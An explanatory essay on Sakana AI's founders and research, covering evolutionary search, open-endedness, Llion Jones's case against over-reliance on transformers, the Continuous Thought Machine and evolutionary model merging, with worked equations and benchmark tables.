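# Sakana AI's founders on evolution, open-ended search and scaling transformers

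## What Sakana AI is and what its founders set out to do

Sakana AI is an AI research company in Tokyo. David Ha, Llion Jones and Ren Ito founded it in July 2023, when most of the industry was investing in ever larger versions of one design, the transformer. They wanted to work from ideas in nature instead, mainly evolution and group behaviour. *Sakana* is Japanese for fish, and the company's logo shows a school of fish with one red fish swimming away. When it announced its first $30 million of funding, Sakana AI explained that the school represents a coherent whole formed from simple rules, and the red fish represents the founders' wish not to do what everyone else was doing. Investors added about $200 million in September 2024, according to Sakana AI's *Announcing Our Series A*, and a similar amount in 2025.

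Ha, the chief executive, traded interest-rate derivatives at Goldman Sachs and later led Google Brain's research team in Tokyo, according to his Sakana AI profile. Much of his research concerned small neural networks shaped by simulated evolution. In 2019, he and Adam Gaier evolved networks whose abilities came almost entirely from their wiring, so they could drive a simulated car even when every connection had the same strength. In *World Models* (2018), Ha and Jürgen Schmidhuber, a pioneer of neural networks, gave a software agent a network that predicts what will happen next in its surroundings, and in one experiment trained the agent entirely inside those predictions. Jones, the chief technology officer, co-wrote "Attention Is All You Need", the 2017 Google paper that introduced the transformer, with seven others. He has since argued, including in a 2025 TED talk, that the field focuses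 too narrowly on the transformer. Ito, the chairman, is a former diplomat who held executive posts at the online marketplace Mercari and at Stability AI.

### Transformers, gradient descent and evolutionary search

A transformer works on text cut into tokens, which are words or pieces of words. It represents each token as a list of numbers and passes the lists through a stack of layers. In each layer, a step called attention computes how relevant the other tokens are to each token and mixes their numbers into that token's own in that proportion, so "bank" ends up with different numbers beside "river" than beside "loan". A language model of this kind then gives a probability to every possible next token. Attention compares tokens in pairs, so a text a thousand times longer needs a million times the computation, as Schmidhuber remarked at a symposium in October 2026 whose talks Sakana AI (2026)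 published.

Training sets the network's weights, the adjustable numbers that determine its output. The usual method is gradient descent. A program measures the error *L* of the network's predictions, works out how *L* would change if a given weight *w* rose slightly, and moves the weight a small step the other way:

$$w \leftarrow w - \eta\,\frac{\partial L}{\partial w}$$

where η sets the size of the step. A single pass forward and back through the network yields this slope for all the weights at once, billions of them if need be. Scaling means doing this with a larger network, more data and more computation. Sato (2025), in *防衛分野における最先端AIの活用*, a talk on frontier AI in defence, spread Sakana's opinion of it over a few slides: make the model bigger, make the data bigger, train for longer, and then a line to the effect that there must be other things to do as well.

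An evolutionary algorithm can improve a design using only scores, without slopes to show which direction is better. Suppose a robot has two settings, leg length and step rate, and its score is 100 minus the squared distance of those settings from (7, 3). The algorithm receives the scores but not this formula. The first generation has four random candidates: (2, 5) scores 71, (5, 1) scores 92, (9, 4) scores 95 and (4, 8) scores 66. The algorithm discards the worst two and breeds from the others. Combining the leg length of each parent with the step rate of the other gives (5, 4) and (9, 1). A small random change to each then gives (6, 4), which scores 98, and (10, 1), which scores 87. The next generation consists of the two parents and these two children, so the best score has risen from 95 to 98.

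Each trial in an evolutionary search returns only one number, a score, whereas gradient descent computes which way to adjust every weight. Engineers therefore train large networks by gradient descent and use evolution for choices that have no gradient, such as the wiring of a network or the text of a program. *World Models*, an early paper of Ha's, divided the work this way, using gradient descent to train the large predictive parts and evolution to tune a controller that had only 867 weights in the car-racing task.

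### Ha's argument from constraint

At the October symposium, Ha said that AI development is about more than putting computation and data into ever-larger models, and that intelligence emerges from constraints. He contrasted modern AI, which grows through abundance, with biological intelligence, which came out of scarcity because evolution selects for doing more with less. He offered brains, language and culture as proof.

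He also described his own experiment, in which he trained a network to make a simulated two-legged robot walk a course. When he limited the robot's size and the energy it could use, the result was a small walker that looked like an insect. With no limits, the algorithm found a giant robot with no brain that fell over towards the exit.

The story supports a narrower claim than the general one. The task was to reach the far end, and a tall enough body can do that by toppling over. An optimiser will use any trick that raises its score, and the limit on size ruled this one out. Ha was constraining the solution. He did not show that using less computation for the search produces a better walker, and a company short of chips has to economise on that computation.

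The same distinction applies to the appeal to nature. Organisms are frugal, and a human brain runs on roughly 20 watts, but the process that produced the brain took more than three billion years and an astronomical number of organisms, most of which left no descendants. Evolution is a precedent for a very wasteful search that yields an efficient product, so a believer in scaling could cite it too. Scarcity also can't be the whole explanation, since bacteria and barnacles live with it and have little or no brain. Sakana AI came close to granting the point when it announced its 2025 funding round. The company called it "debatable" whether intelligence requires such constraints, and insisted only that human intelligence did result from them.

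Ha also uses the image of a school of fish. He told the symposium that intelligence is not just about the individual fish; "it's the school". In 2023 he told CNBC, in a remark reproduced in ITPro's *Ex-Google AI experts launch new startup with tech inspired by nature*, that Sakana might use many smaller models, each with its own strengths and a smaller set of data, which would communicate to solve a problem. The idea has since shifted. Sakana AI's *Sakana Fugu*, which introduced a product for coordinating models, still says that the strongest systems will be collaborative rather than monolithic, but by October 2026 Ha was talking about combining Sakana's models with the rest of the world's frontier models. Unlike a system made only of small models, this depends on someone having paid for the frontier models.

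"Everyone's kind of doing the same thing", Ha told the news agency AFP in The Standard's *Top Japan start up Sakana AI touts nature inspired tech*. He said they gather the world's data, build a gigantic model and use a great deal of energy. In his view, a newcomer is unlikely to succeed that way, especially in Japan, where the means to run power-hungry data centres are scarce. When Sakana AI announced a new laboratory in June 2026, it made sample-efficient methods, which reach a good result after few trials, a research aim. Its main example is ShinkaEvolve, a system that evolves computer programs and solved complex optimisation problems with 150 samples.

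That is an impressively small number for evolutionary search. But language models write the candidate programs, so each trial starts from knowledge that someone gained by scaling. Scarcity gives Sakana a good reason to look for methods that use few resources, but it doesn't ensure that those methods will beat ones that use more. Better-equipped rivals could also adopt them, particularly as the company says it will publish openly.

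### Open-endedness, in algorithms and in laboratories

Life on Earth has kept producing new forms for as long as it has existed, with no final form to aim at. Researchers call a process of this sort open-ended. Edward Hughes and colleagues at Google DeepMind made the idea exact in *Open-Endedness is Essential for Artificial Superhuman Intelligence* (2024). They imagine a system that turns out a sequence of artifacts, which might be designs, proofs or moves in a game, and an observer who has seen the first *t* of them and tries to predict number *T*. Write ℓ(*t*, *T*) for the observer's error. The artifacts are novel if, for an observer who stops learning at *t*, there is always something still harder to predict further on: for every *T* there is a later *T′* with

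$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T')] > \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

They are learnable if a longer history always helps, so that whenever *t* < *t′* < *T*,

$$\mathbb{E}[\ell(t',T)] < \mathbb{E}[\ell(t,T)]$$

A system is open-ended relative to that observer when both conditions hold. Television static fails because watching it never helps anyone predict the next frame. A clock also fails, because it no longer surprises a person who has watched it for a day.

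Hughes and colleagues argue from this definition that a superhuman intelligence would have to be open-ended with humanity as the observer, meaning it would keep making discoveries that are new to people and that people can learn from. A foundation model, which is a large model trained on broad data and adaptable to many tasks, learns from a fixed stock of data, so a patient enough observer would eventually find nothing new in it. But it does have a sense of what people find interesting, which earlier open-ended searches lacked, and Hughes and colleagues think combining foundation models with open-ended search is a promising route. Their conclusion depends on what "superhuman" means. Someone who applies the word to any system that outperforms people at every existing task, whether or not it discovers anything, has no reason to accept it. The paper also gives no reason to stop making foundation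 models larger.

Kenneth Stanley and Joel Lehman argued in their book *Why Greatness Cannot Be Planned* (2015) that a search might do better without a goal. The steps that lead to an ambitious result often look nothing like it, so a search that keeps only what resembles the goal discards them. The engineers who developed vacuum tubes were not trying to build a computer, and anyone in 1850 who had funded only computer-like research would have missed them. Stanley found another example on Picbreeder, a website where visitors bred images by choosing the ones they liked. He bred a picture of a car from one that looked like an alien's face, whose eyes became the wheels.

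Stanley and Lehman's experiments with simulated robots in a maze support the same point. When evolution rewarded robots for getting closer to the exit, the population piled up in dead ends near it, and on a hard maze only 3 runs in 40 succeeded. When it rewarded robots for ending up somewhere new, 39 runs in 40 succeeded. Stanley and Lehman also reported that this advantage mostly vanished when they opened the outer wall, because robots could then reach new places by wandering away from the maze. They accept that objectives work well for modest aims a step or two away. Their argument applies when progress on the measure leads away from the goal, and much of the disagreement between Sakana and its opponents is about whether the measures that scaling improves are misleading in this way.

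In *Introducing Sakana AI's Frontier Intelligence Group*, Sakana AI (2026) names "Greatness Cannot Be Planned" as a core philosophy of the company and applies it to managing people. Researchers should have time, freedom to fail and no pressure to raise benchmark scores. Its example is a botanist who discovered liquid crystals while studying cholesterol derivatives in carrots, though anecdotes like this leave out similar research that found nothing. The June announcement instead uses "open-ended" to describe software, such as the Darwin Gödel Machine, which keeps a growing lineage of programs that rewrite their own code. Researchers with this freedom could still build only conventional transformers, and a firm with strict quarterly targets could build a search that keeps an archive of past candidates and branches from the odd ones, so success with one approach is weak evidence for the other.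 Robert Lange, a Sakana researcher, does want to connect them. He told the symposium that he would like an automated scientist with the spirit of the Frontier Intelligence Group, less focused on climbing benchmarks.

### From combining models to training one

For three years Sakana left pretraining, the first and most expensive stage of building a large model, to others. In its 2025 funding announcement, the company described training yet another large model from scratch as reinventing the wheel and said Japan should concentrate on post-training, which adapts a pretrained model to particular uses. Sakana made its Namazu models this way, by adapting open models from abroad to Japanese.

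In June 2026 the company opened its Recursive Self-Improvement Lab, which is to build AI systems that carry out the research behind their own successors. Models designed to act as agents would power The AI Scientist, Sakana's system for automating research, which would in turn help to build better models. On 18 September the company started the Frontier Intelligence Group, which focuses instead on long-term, speculative work on alternatives to the current paradigm. Six days later, the company announced in *The Next Frontier* (2026) that Schmidhuber was joining as chief scientific adviser. He had written about recursive self-improvement as early as his 1987 thesis, and he was to help guide the new lab, particularly towards models that predict the physical consequences of a robot's actions.

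The Frontier Intelligence Group's founding statement is more cautious than the company's slogans. In it, the group lists faults in present systems, including confident falsehoods, trouble with truly novel situations and heavy energy use, and says it would be surprised if no major breakthroughs remained. But it accepts that scaling the current paradigm might achieve artificial general intelligence (AGI), and says that even then Sakana would want systems that learn with the data or energy efficiency of a human brain. The group asserts that search and recombination get more out of less computation and that the field explores too little. Neither claim implies that scaled transformers will fall short of general or superhuman intelligence, and the group leaves that question open.

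On 26 October Takuya Akiba, Sakana's chief scientist, announced that the company would pretrain its own language models, provisionally named Sawara. It planned to start pretraining a small version in December 2026, release the weights in spring 2027 if all goes well, and follow with a larger version. Akiba said that building models was getting cheaper as data, training recipes and software became more accessible, that specialised models sometimes beat general ones, and that research on self-improvement needs a model that the researchers control at every stage. Ha also argued from cost. According to 凤凰网's *获英伟达投资，Sakana AI CEO称基础模型贬值最快、从零训练已可行* (2026), a Chinese report of his CNBC interview of 30 November, he called the early decision not to spend on large models strategic and said that training from scratch has now become practical. Faisal (2026), in *Sakana AI Begins Work on Sawara, Japan's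 Homegrown Foundation Model*, reports that Ha told TechCrunch pretraining was all Sakana lacked to be a "full-stack company".

This reverses the advice of 2025 but is less of a departure from the founding aims, since the company always said it would develop new kinds of foundation models, and Ha's objection was to relying on size. Akiba tried to reconcile the two by treating progress as computation multiplied by research efficiency, meaning how much a team learns from each experiment. He cited an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that final training runs took only about 10% of OpenAI's research computation, with much of the rest going to trial and error. By that formula, a team with a tenth of the computation keeps pace if it learns ten times as much from each unit. But trial and error also needs chips, as Akiba acknowledged, and a rich laboratory that became equally efficient would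 regain its whole lead.

Ha often says that foundation models are among the fastest-depreciating assets in history. That makes it cheaper to enter the business but less rewarding to own a model, so the stronger reasons for building Sawara are probably control and national independence. Ha presents pretraining as one of three pillars of Japanese AI sovereignty, along with post-training and the orchestration of several models. Akiba gave no size, training budget or architecture for Sawara, and the uses he listed (tool use, coding and long tasks) are ones the big laboratories also pursue. If Sawara performs nearly as well as models trained with far more computation, it will be the best evidence yet for Ha's argument from constraint. An ordinary small model would still be useful to Japanese factories and ministries, but it would owe little to the company's ideas about evolution and collective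 behavior.

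## Jones's case that AI research is too narrow, and the case for transformers

Jones set out his reasons for looking beyond transformers at the TED AI conference in San Francisco in October 2025. VentureBeat reported that week that he was "absolutely sick" of the design he had helped to invent. He did say so, as a joke about having worked on it longer than anyone except perhaps his seven co-authors. The argument around the joke, in the recording published as TED Talks Daily's *How competition is stifling AI breakthroughs* (2026), goes roughly like this:

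1. AI research has never had so much money and talent, and the pressure that comes with them narrows it. Investors want returns. Anyone doing standard work has to assume that three or four other groups are doing the same, so researchers rush out safe papers.
2. Something similar happened before 2017. Researchers kept altering recurrent neural networks, which read a text one word at a time and carry a memory forward, mostly for small gains. Much of that work lost its point once transformers came.
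3. Transformers are so powerful and flexible that they discourage people from looking for anything better.
4. A breakthrough may therefore be close without anyone looking for it, so the field should explore more.

Jones wants to change the balance of AI research. He told the TED audience that plenty of valuable work on transformers remains and that nobody should throw the technology away. According to MUIP's *Beyond the Transformer* (2026), an account of a March 2026 event held by the venture-capital arm of the Japanese bank MUFG, he said he had not "suddenly become anti-Transformer" and recommended giving a small subset of teams 5 to 10% freedom. At a panel in Munich in January, summarised in Stellar Moments' *Closing the Intelligence Gap* (2026), he said that most of Sakana's resources go towards exploiting current technology.

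Jones said in his TED talk that progress took a conceptual leap, throwing away recurrence, but he gave a more complicated account in Munich. There he called the transformer an engineering breakthrough rather than an architectural one. Its parts, including attention, already existed in recurrent networks, and the team rearranged them so that a chip could process all the words of a text at once. He said this makes processing a thousand words a thousand times faster. On this account, work on recurrent networks was hardly wasted, because it supplied the parts for their replacement. The 2017 team also had a clear target, since its headline results were record scores in machine translation. The story supports giving good researchers time and leaving them alone, but it's weaker evidence for working without a goal.

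Jones also doesn't measure how narrow the field has become. If AI research grew tenfold while the exploratory share halved, there would still be five times as much exploration as before. And when the best available option is very good, it makes sense to search less, because a better one is harder to find. To show that the field explores too little, Jones needs a reason why laboratories undervalue exploration. A good reason, which he doesn't spell out, is that whoever finds a new design and publishes it can't keep most of the benefit. Google, for example, published the transformer, and OpenAI built ChatGPT on it.

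### Data, generalisation and the 2029 forecasts

Jones's two main technical complaints about AI are its poor data efficiency and poor generalisation. He told the MUIP audience that self-driving cars work in California because companies have collected enough data there, but a 16-year-old learns to drive with perhaps a millionth as much. He asked why a car trained in California can't drive in Paris when a person who learned in California can.

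The comparison overstates how quickly the teenager learns, because the teenager starts lessons with sixteen years of seeing and moving and a brain that evolution shaped for both. A robotaxi also needs permits, not just skill, before it can work in Paris. But language models show a similar gap. The organisers of BabyLM, a competition to train models on child-sized amounts of text, estimate that a child meets fewer than 100 million words by the age of 13, while large models train on trillions.

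The transformer's role in this problem is less clear. The cause could be gradient descent, training on recorded data instead of by acting in the world, or the lack of anything like an evolved starting point. A new architecture trained in the same way on the same kind of data might need just as much of it. Jones's complaints are a good reason to study learning, but they don't show that the architecture is what needs replacing.

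He also does not predict that AI will stall. In March he said that artificial general intelligence (AGI), taken literally, has arguably existed since large language models arrived, because they can attempt any task. He thinks people who say AGI usually mean a system more intelligent than any human at every task. Asked about the futurist Ray Kurzweil's forecast of human-level AI by 2029, he said he could "imagine" such predictions being right. He objected to relying on scale because he thought a breakthrough would get there far more efficiently.

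*Continuous Thought Machines* (Darlow, Regan and colleagues, 2025), which lists Jones as its last author, calls the cost and data demands of scaling "unsustainable" and argues that AI must make time a central component if it is eventually to rival human brains. That comes close to saying that ordinary transformers won't suffice, which is a stronger position than Jones took in his 2026 remarks, where he left the question open.

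### Kaiser's reply and the steeper curve

On 5 May 2026 in San Francisco, Jones debated Łukasz Kaiser, another of the transformer's inventors, who later co-invented OpenAI's reasoning models. Pathway's *Transformers vs. Post-Transformers* (2026) billed the event as a boxing match of ideas, with an applause meter. Pathway, which organised the debate, is developing its own successor to the transformer. Its chief scientific officer, Adrian Kosowski, and Mathias Lechner of Liquid AI were on Jones's side.

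Kaiser argued that transformers work, keep getting better with scale and can be fixed where they have faults. Reasoning models, his own field, are an example. A transformer puts each token through a set number of layers, which may be too little computation for a hard problem. Reasoning models write out intermediate steps and read them back, so they can do more computation by writing more. Jones had compared this in Munich to a person who can't think in their head and has to write every thought down in English before answering. He would rather have a model reason internally, without turning each step into words. Writing out the steps may be an ugly fix, but it has worked very well.

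Sakana AI's own work provides another example. Its Frontier Intelligence Group lists a project with the chipmaker NVIDIA on sparsity, an idea based on how the brain activates only the neurons it needs. The project used this idea from nature to make transformers with billions of parameters faster and more efficient. The debate is therefore partly about what counts as a transformer, since someone who uses the name for every repaired design will never conclude that transformers have been beaten.

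A well-known argument from AI history supports Kaiser's position. In *The Bitter Lesson*, Sutton (2019) concluded from 70 years of research that general methods that make use of computation are eventually the most effective, by a large margin. Researchers tend to build in human knowledge because it helps during a single project. Over a slightly longer time, computation gets much cheaper, and methods that can use more of it overtake the handcrafted ones, as search did in chess. The lesson favours any method that scales, which could include evolutionary search as well as transformers. But it counts against designs whose main attraction is that they resemble the brain.

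*The Hardware Lottery*, a 2020 essay by Sara Hooker, argues that an idea can win because it suits the available chips and software, whatever its merits. Neural networks trained by gradient descent existed in the 1980s but took off only after researchers ran them on graphics chips built for video games. Transformers also benefited from suiting their hardware, but by design. Jones said in Munich that the team had looked at Google's AI chips and asked how to push data through them as fast as possible. He added that most researchers would agree that recurrent networks would work just as well if they scaled as effectively. If a rival to the transformer does badly on today's chips, the cause may therefore be unsuitable hardware or a flaw in the idea itself.

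Jones conceded in the debate that any challenger has to scale. Kaiser in turn offered a test that allows for bad luck with hardware: a rival may start out 50 times slower, as long as its curve is steeper. The curve in question shows how error falls as computation grows, and for language models it roughly follows a power law. Suppose, with invented numbers, that a transformer's error is $C^{-0.05}$, where *C* is computation in some convenient unit, and that a rival needs 50 times the computation to get started but improves faster, with an error of $(C/50)^{-0.10}$. The rival has the lower error when

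$$\left(\frac{C}{50}\right)^{-0.10} < C^{-0.05}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad C > 50^{2} = 2{,}500.$$

In general, if the transformer's exponent is *a* and the rival's is *b*, the curves cross at $50^{\,b/(b-a)}$. With *b* = 0.06 the crossing moves out to 50⁶, or about 1.6 × 10¹⁰.

| Computation *C* | Transformer | Rival, exponent 0.10 | Rival, exponent 0.06 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.79 | 0.93 | 0.96 |
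| 2,500 | 0.68 | 0.68 | 0.79 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.50 | 0.37 | 0.55 |
| 1.6 × 10¹⁰ | 0.31 | 0.14 | 0.31 |

Both rivals have steeper curves than the transformer, but only one crosses the transformer's curve soon enough to be much use. Jones said in March that the computation used to train AI models doubles every six months. At that rate, starting from *C* = 1, the field would reach the first crossing in under six years and the second in about seventeen.

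The transformer's own curve is a slow one. As Forethought's *The Scaling Paradox* points out, the usual charts of these laws have logarithmic axes, which hide how quickly returns diminish. With an exponent of 0.05, halving the error takes 2²⁰ times the computation, about a million times as much, or ten years of doubling at Jones's rate. A modest improvement in the exponent would be worth a great deal. (Error on predicting text is only a stand-in for usefulness, and small falls in it have sometimes come with large gains in ability.)

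The test is awkward for a small laboratory to apply. Over a hundredfold range of computation, the transformer's error in this example falls by 21%, the weaker rival's by 24% and the stronger rival's by 37%. Tuning one system more carefully than the other could easily hide or create the difference between the transformer and the weaker rival, and a curve measured on small runs may bend later. Still, a series of small runs is far cheaper than building a frontier model. The test is also compatible with what Jones wants, because somebody has to fund the runs in which the rival still looks worse. Sakana AI similarly says of its own long bets that one jump away from a strong paradigm may well take researchers somewhere that looks worse.

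### The Continuous Thought Machine

Jones's example of such a bet is the Continuous Thought Machine, or CTM. An employee proposed giving artificial neural networks the synchronisation seen between neurons in brains, and Jones told him to work on it for a week. This grew into the paper by Darlow and colleagues, which NeurIPS, a leading AI conference, chose as a spotlight.

The version that classifies photographs first uses a conventional network, a ResNet, to turn the image into a grid of features. The CTM computes these features once, then processes them over 50 internal steps, called ticks. In each tick, it attends to some of the features using the same attention operation as a transformer. A shared network, the synapse model, then combines the result with the current activity of the CTM's 4,096 neurons to produce a new input for each neuron.

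In most networks, a neuron applies one fixed formula to its latest input. Each CTM neuron has its own small network, called a neuron-level model, which computes the neuron's next activity from its recent incoming signals. Two neurons that receive the same signals can therefore respond with different rhythms. Darlow and colleagues found that signal histories of 10 to 100 ticks worked well.

The CTM then bases its answer on how pairs of neurons have behaved together over time. Leaving out some scaling, the synchronisation of neurons *i* and *j* after *t* ticks is

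$$S_{ij}^{t} = \sum_{\tau=1}^{t} z_i^{\tau} z_j^{\tau}$$

where *z* is a neuron's activity at each tick. Say one neuron's activity is 1, −1, 1 over three ticks. A partner with the same pattern gives a synchronisation of 3, and a partner with −1, 1, 1 gives −1. At the third tick both partners have the same activity, so a snapshot couldn't tell them apart. The CTM tracks a random selection of pairs. It computes its guess at the image's class from some of them and its next direction of attention from others. Training uses the average of the error at its best tick and the error at its most confident one, which lets it finish easy images early.

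On ImageNet, a standard test with a thousand classes, the CTM's first choice was right for 72.47% of images. Darlow and colleagues say that this is not state of the art and that they wanted to share a new way of solving the task. The plain ResNet-152, the network they adapted to supply the features, scores higher, at about 78% in its widely used PyTorch version, though with different cropping of the images. The CTM's confidence estimates were a stronger result. For most images its certainty reached at least 80% within ten ticks, and its probabilities matched how often it was right, a property Jones often praises. However, Darlow and colleagues got those probabilities by averaging over ticks, and averaging several predictions tends to curb overconfidence in ordinary networks too.

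Sequential puzzles suit the CTM better. Darlow and colleagues tested it on finding routes through mazes and on parity, which means tracking whether the number of negative values in a list is odd or even. On these tasks it beat LSTMs, an older type of recurrent network that Schmidhuber co-invented. This is useful evidence that neuron-level models and synchronisation improve recurrent networks, but the architecture Jones wants to replace is the transformer.

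Later work suggests that the CTM's "thought" on photographs is more routine than it first looked. In *Riding the Fixed-Point Curve*, Hannagan (2026) took the released ImageNet model and, at every tick, gave each image the attention instructions that the CTM had produced for a different image. Accuracy fell only from 72.3% to 67.5%. When Hannagan froze the instructions at the first tick, it fell to 48%. So the CTM needs to move its attention, but it moves it in mostly the same way for every image. Much of the recognition also happens early. In a test with 50 classes, a simple classifier could identify the class from the neurons' activity after one tick 79% of the time, against 75% from the average of the image features alone. Darlow and colleagues also reported that only 3 of 8,196 neuron pairs learned to weight recent ticks more heavily than old ones on ImageNet, compared with about 3% of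 pairs on mazes.

None of this meets Kaiser's test. Darlow and colleagues did not train CTMs and transformers at a series of increasing training budgets, so their scaling slopes can't be compared. *Think Sparse, Predict Dense*, a July 2026 follow-up that uses a CTM to sharpen images, leaves even a comparison with matched recurrent networks for later. Each tick of a CTM also depends on the one before, so the design gives up some of the parallel processing that Jones credits for the transformer's success. The hardware lottery could therefore excuse a slow start, but not a flat scaling curve.

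### Progress since the talk

In its report on the TED talk, VentureBeat added that larger transformers might be approaching diminishing returns. Results over the following year counted against that idea. When Epoch AI launched the hardest tier of its mathematics benchmark, FrontierMath, in July 2025, the best model scored about 5%, and scores have since risen severalfold. Jones himself told the MUIP audience in March 2026 that coding agents were still making major advances.

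Jones's complaint about generalisation is harder to judge. Stellar Moments describes two examples from the Munich panel in January 2026. Jones's team had built a benchmark, Sudoku Bench, from puzzles in which expert setters combine new rules, and the leading language models struggled badly with it although they could solve ordinary sudoku. Raphaël Millière, a philosopher at Oxford, said that image models can draw a pelican riding a bicycle but produce the same picture when asked for a bicycle riding a pelican. A young child manages the reversal easily. Both examples fit the complaint, but they are almost a year old, and Jones said in March that people have to try the technology every month to know what it can do.

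How far these results vindicate transformers depends on what is inside the models, which outsiders know little about. In 2023 OpenAI described GPT-4 as a transformer-style model but withheld its size and other details of its architecture, and the big laboratories have since disclosed similarly little about their leading closed models. Outsiders therefore can't tell how much of the gain on FrontierMath came from size, changes to the network or better training in reasoning. The gain is strong evidence for the whole approach, and for Kaiser's point about absorbing fixes, but weaker evidence about any particular ingredient.

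Rapid progress also can't show whether the balance of research is right. In September 2016 Google moved its translation service to recurrent networks and reported about 60% fewer errors than with its previous system. Someone arguing then that the field should stick with recurrence could have cited excellent recent results, yet the transformer was only nine months away. To judge the balance, we would have to compare the progress we got with the progress a different mix of research would have brought, which nobody can observe. This gives Jones only limited support, because his argument is as consistent with progress under transformers as with stagnation. A rival with a measurably steeper curve would be much better evidence for him.

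Progress does change the best way to explore. If transformers can soon do much of the work of research, improving them now may be the quickest way to find their replacement, and Sakana AI calls recursive self-improvement a natural option for finding the next breakthrough. Jones has some experience of AI doing such work. He told the MUIP audience that when he started the company, he tried to write his own machine-learning framework and gave up because it was too complex. A year later he tried again with Anthropic's model Claude, which wrote more than 95% of the code, and he had a usable prototype in weeks.

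## Evolving combinations of existing models

A new architecture has to go through expensive training before anyone can judge it. Sakana AI's first widely noticed method, Evolutionary Model Merge, avoids that expense by searching for good ways to combine transformers that other people have trained. Akiba, Shing and colleagues described it in *Evolutionary Optimization of Model Merging Recipes* (2024). Enthusiasts were already merging models by hand, and their merged models dominated a public leaderboard, but they chose the models and proportions by instinct. Akiba and colleagues compared this to alchemy and used an evolutionary algorithm to choose the proportions.

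### Adding up what models have learned

Developers make most specialised language models by training a copy of a general one, the base model, further on, say, Japanese text or maths problems. Write θ for the full list of a model's weights. Subtracting the base model's weights from the specialised model's gives a list of changes, known as the task vector:

$$\tau_k = \theta_k - \theta_{\text{base}}$$

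A simple merge adds several task vectors to the base, each multiplied by a number λ that sets how much it counts:

$$\theta_{\text{new}} = \theta_{\text{base}} + \sum_k \lambda_k \tau_k$$

It's a little surprising that this works, since nobody trained the combined weights. Song and Zheng's survey, *Model Merging in the Era of Large Language Models* (2026), names the models' shared base as the most important reason. Two networks trained separately can store the same feature in different places, so averaging them mixes unrelated features. Models trained from the same base keep their features in the same places, and their weights stay close together. This closeness matters because the averaged model's error is at most $\tfrac{L}{8}\lVert\theta_1-\theta_2\rVert^2$ above the mean of the two models' errors, where $\theta_1$ and $\theta_2$ are their weights and *L* limits how sharply the error curves.

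Task vectors can still interfere with each other. A method called TIES resets each model's smallest changes to zero, uses a vote among the remaining changes to decide whether each weight should go up or down, and combines only the changes in the chosen direction. Another method, DARE, deletes each change with probability *p* and divides the remaining changes by 1 − *p*, so fewer changes conflict while the average change stays the same. Akiba and colleagues used the two together.

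Suppose a weight is 0.50 in the base model and 0.62, 0.46 and 0.58 in three specialised models. The changes are +0.12, −0.04 and +0.08. With *p* = 0.5, DARE might delete the third change and double the other two, giving +0.24 and −0.08. If every model has the same λ of 0.6, the larger change wins the vote, so TIES ignores the −0.08. The merged weight is 0.50 + 0.6 × 0.24 = 0.644. A computer repeats this calculation for all seven billion weights.

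### The search for a recipe

The main experiment combined three models with seven billion weights each, all descended from Mistral 7B. Shisa Gamma specialised in Japanese, while WizardMath and Abel specialised in English-language maths. Each model had two numbers to tune, its λ and its density (the share of its changes that DARE keeps), making six in all. Akiba and colleagues also tried separate settings for different groups of layers, but saw no notable improvement with so little data.

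They tuned the six numbers with CMA-ES, short for covariance matrix adaptation evolution strategy. This algorithm keeps a current best guess *m* and draws each generation of candidates from a cloud around it:

$$x^{(k)} = m + \sigma z^{(k)}, \qquad z^{(k)} \sim \mathcal{N}(0, C)$$

Here σ sets the size of the cloud and the matrix *C* sets its shape. After scoring the candidates, the algorithm moves *m* towards the better ones and stretches the cloud in directions that led to better scores. The population size was 4 + ⌊3 ln 6⌋ = 9. Each candidate recipe produced a complete merged model, which was tested on 1,069 school maths problems translated into Japanese. An answer counted only if the final number was right and the reasoning was in Japanese. The search ran for 1,000 trials, or about 111 generations, and kept the recipe with the best score.

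Akiba and colleagues also evolved the route that data takes through the layers, leaving the weights unchanged. They call this merging in data flow space. A token's numbers might pass from a layer of model A to a layer of model B and later return to model A. Two 32-layer models have 64 layers in total, so choosing any layer, or none, at each of 60 steps would allow 65⁶⁰ routes, around 10¹⁰⁹. Akiba and colleagues instead laid out the 64 layers in order, repeated the sequence three times, and used evolution to switch each of the 192 slots on or off. That still leaves 2¹⁹² routes, about 6 × 10⁵⁷. They also evolved a set of factors that rescale the numbers passing between layers, since a layer works poorly on inputs unlike those it was trained on. Removing the factors cut performance by more than 20%.

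The final test used 250 different maths problems, plus a suite of nine tasks for general ability in Japanese.

| Model | Japanese maths (%) | General Japanese |
|---|---|---|
| Shisa Gamma 7B | 9.6 | 66.1 |
| WizardMath 7B | 18.4 | 60.1 |
| Abel 7B | 30.0 | 56.5 |
| DARE-TIES, settings not optimised | 35.2 | 66.3 |
| Best fine-tuned model (WizardMath) | 43.2 | 55.9 |
| Evolved merge of weights, 7B | 52.0 | 70.5 |
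| Evolved merge of weights and route, 10B | 55.2 | 66.2 |
| Japanese StableLM 70B | 17.2 | 68.3 |
| Swallow 70B | 13.6 | 71.5 |
| GPT-4 | 78.8 | – |

In 2024 it was impressive for a 7B model to beat one 70B model on general Japanese and come close to another. Leading models can now easily solve school maths of this kind, so the method is more interesting today than the scores.

Part of the gain came from getting the models to answer in the right language. WizardMath scored 83.2% on the English version of the benchmark, and Akiba and colleagues found that a larger English maths model sometimes reasoned correctly but lost the mark for writing in English. The general Japanese suite also includes a maths task, with different prompting and worked examples. WizardMath scored 38.8 there and the evolved merge of weights scored 50.0, so the merge led its best ingredient by 11 points instead of 22.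 The larger merge scored only 40.0 there. In the main test it beat the smaller merge by eight problems out of 250, which could easily be luck.

Some results look like a new combination of abilities. One question required arithmetic and the knowledge that the Japanese festival of Setsubun falls on the day before the start of spring. The merged model answered it correctly, while WizardMath failed even with an English translation. Akiba and colleagues chose that example as an illustration, so it doesn't show how often this happens.

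### How much is due to evolution

DARE-TIES scored 35.2 with settings from a popular tutorial and 52.0 with evolved settings, so tuning clearly mattered. But many kinds of search can tune six numbers. Bayesian optimisation, for example, fits a statistical model of how the settings affect the score and uses it to choose the next trial. It suits problems with few settings and trials that take a lot of computation, so it might well find an equally good recipe in fewer trials. Akiba and colleagues compared their merges with untuned merges and with fine-tuning, but not with recipes found by Bayesian or random search. That comparison would have been easy to set up, because they ran CMA-ES from Optuna, a software library that Akiba helped to create. Optuna's default method is a form of Bayesian optimisation.

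The search took little computation compared with pretraining, but probably not compared with the fine-tuning it outperformed. Each fine-tuning run went through the 1,069 problems three times, whereas the search attempted all of them a thousand times, generating over a million answers. The search may have made better use of scarce data than of scarce computation. Crisostomi (2026), in *Model Merging*, describes a later method, MERGE³, that uses a statistical theory from exam design to estimate how good a merged model is with far less testing, cutting the computation needed for evaluation by up to 50 times.

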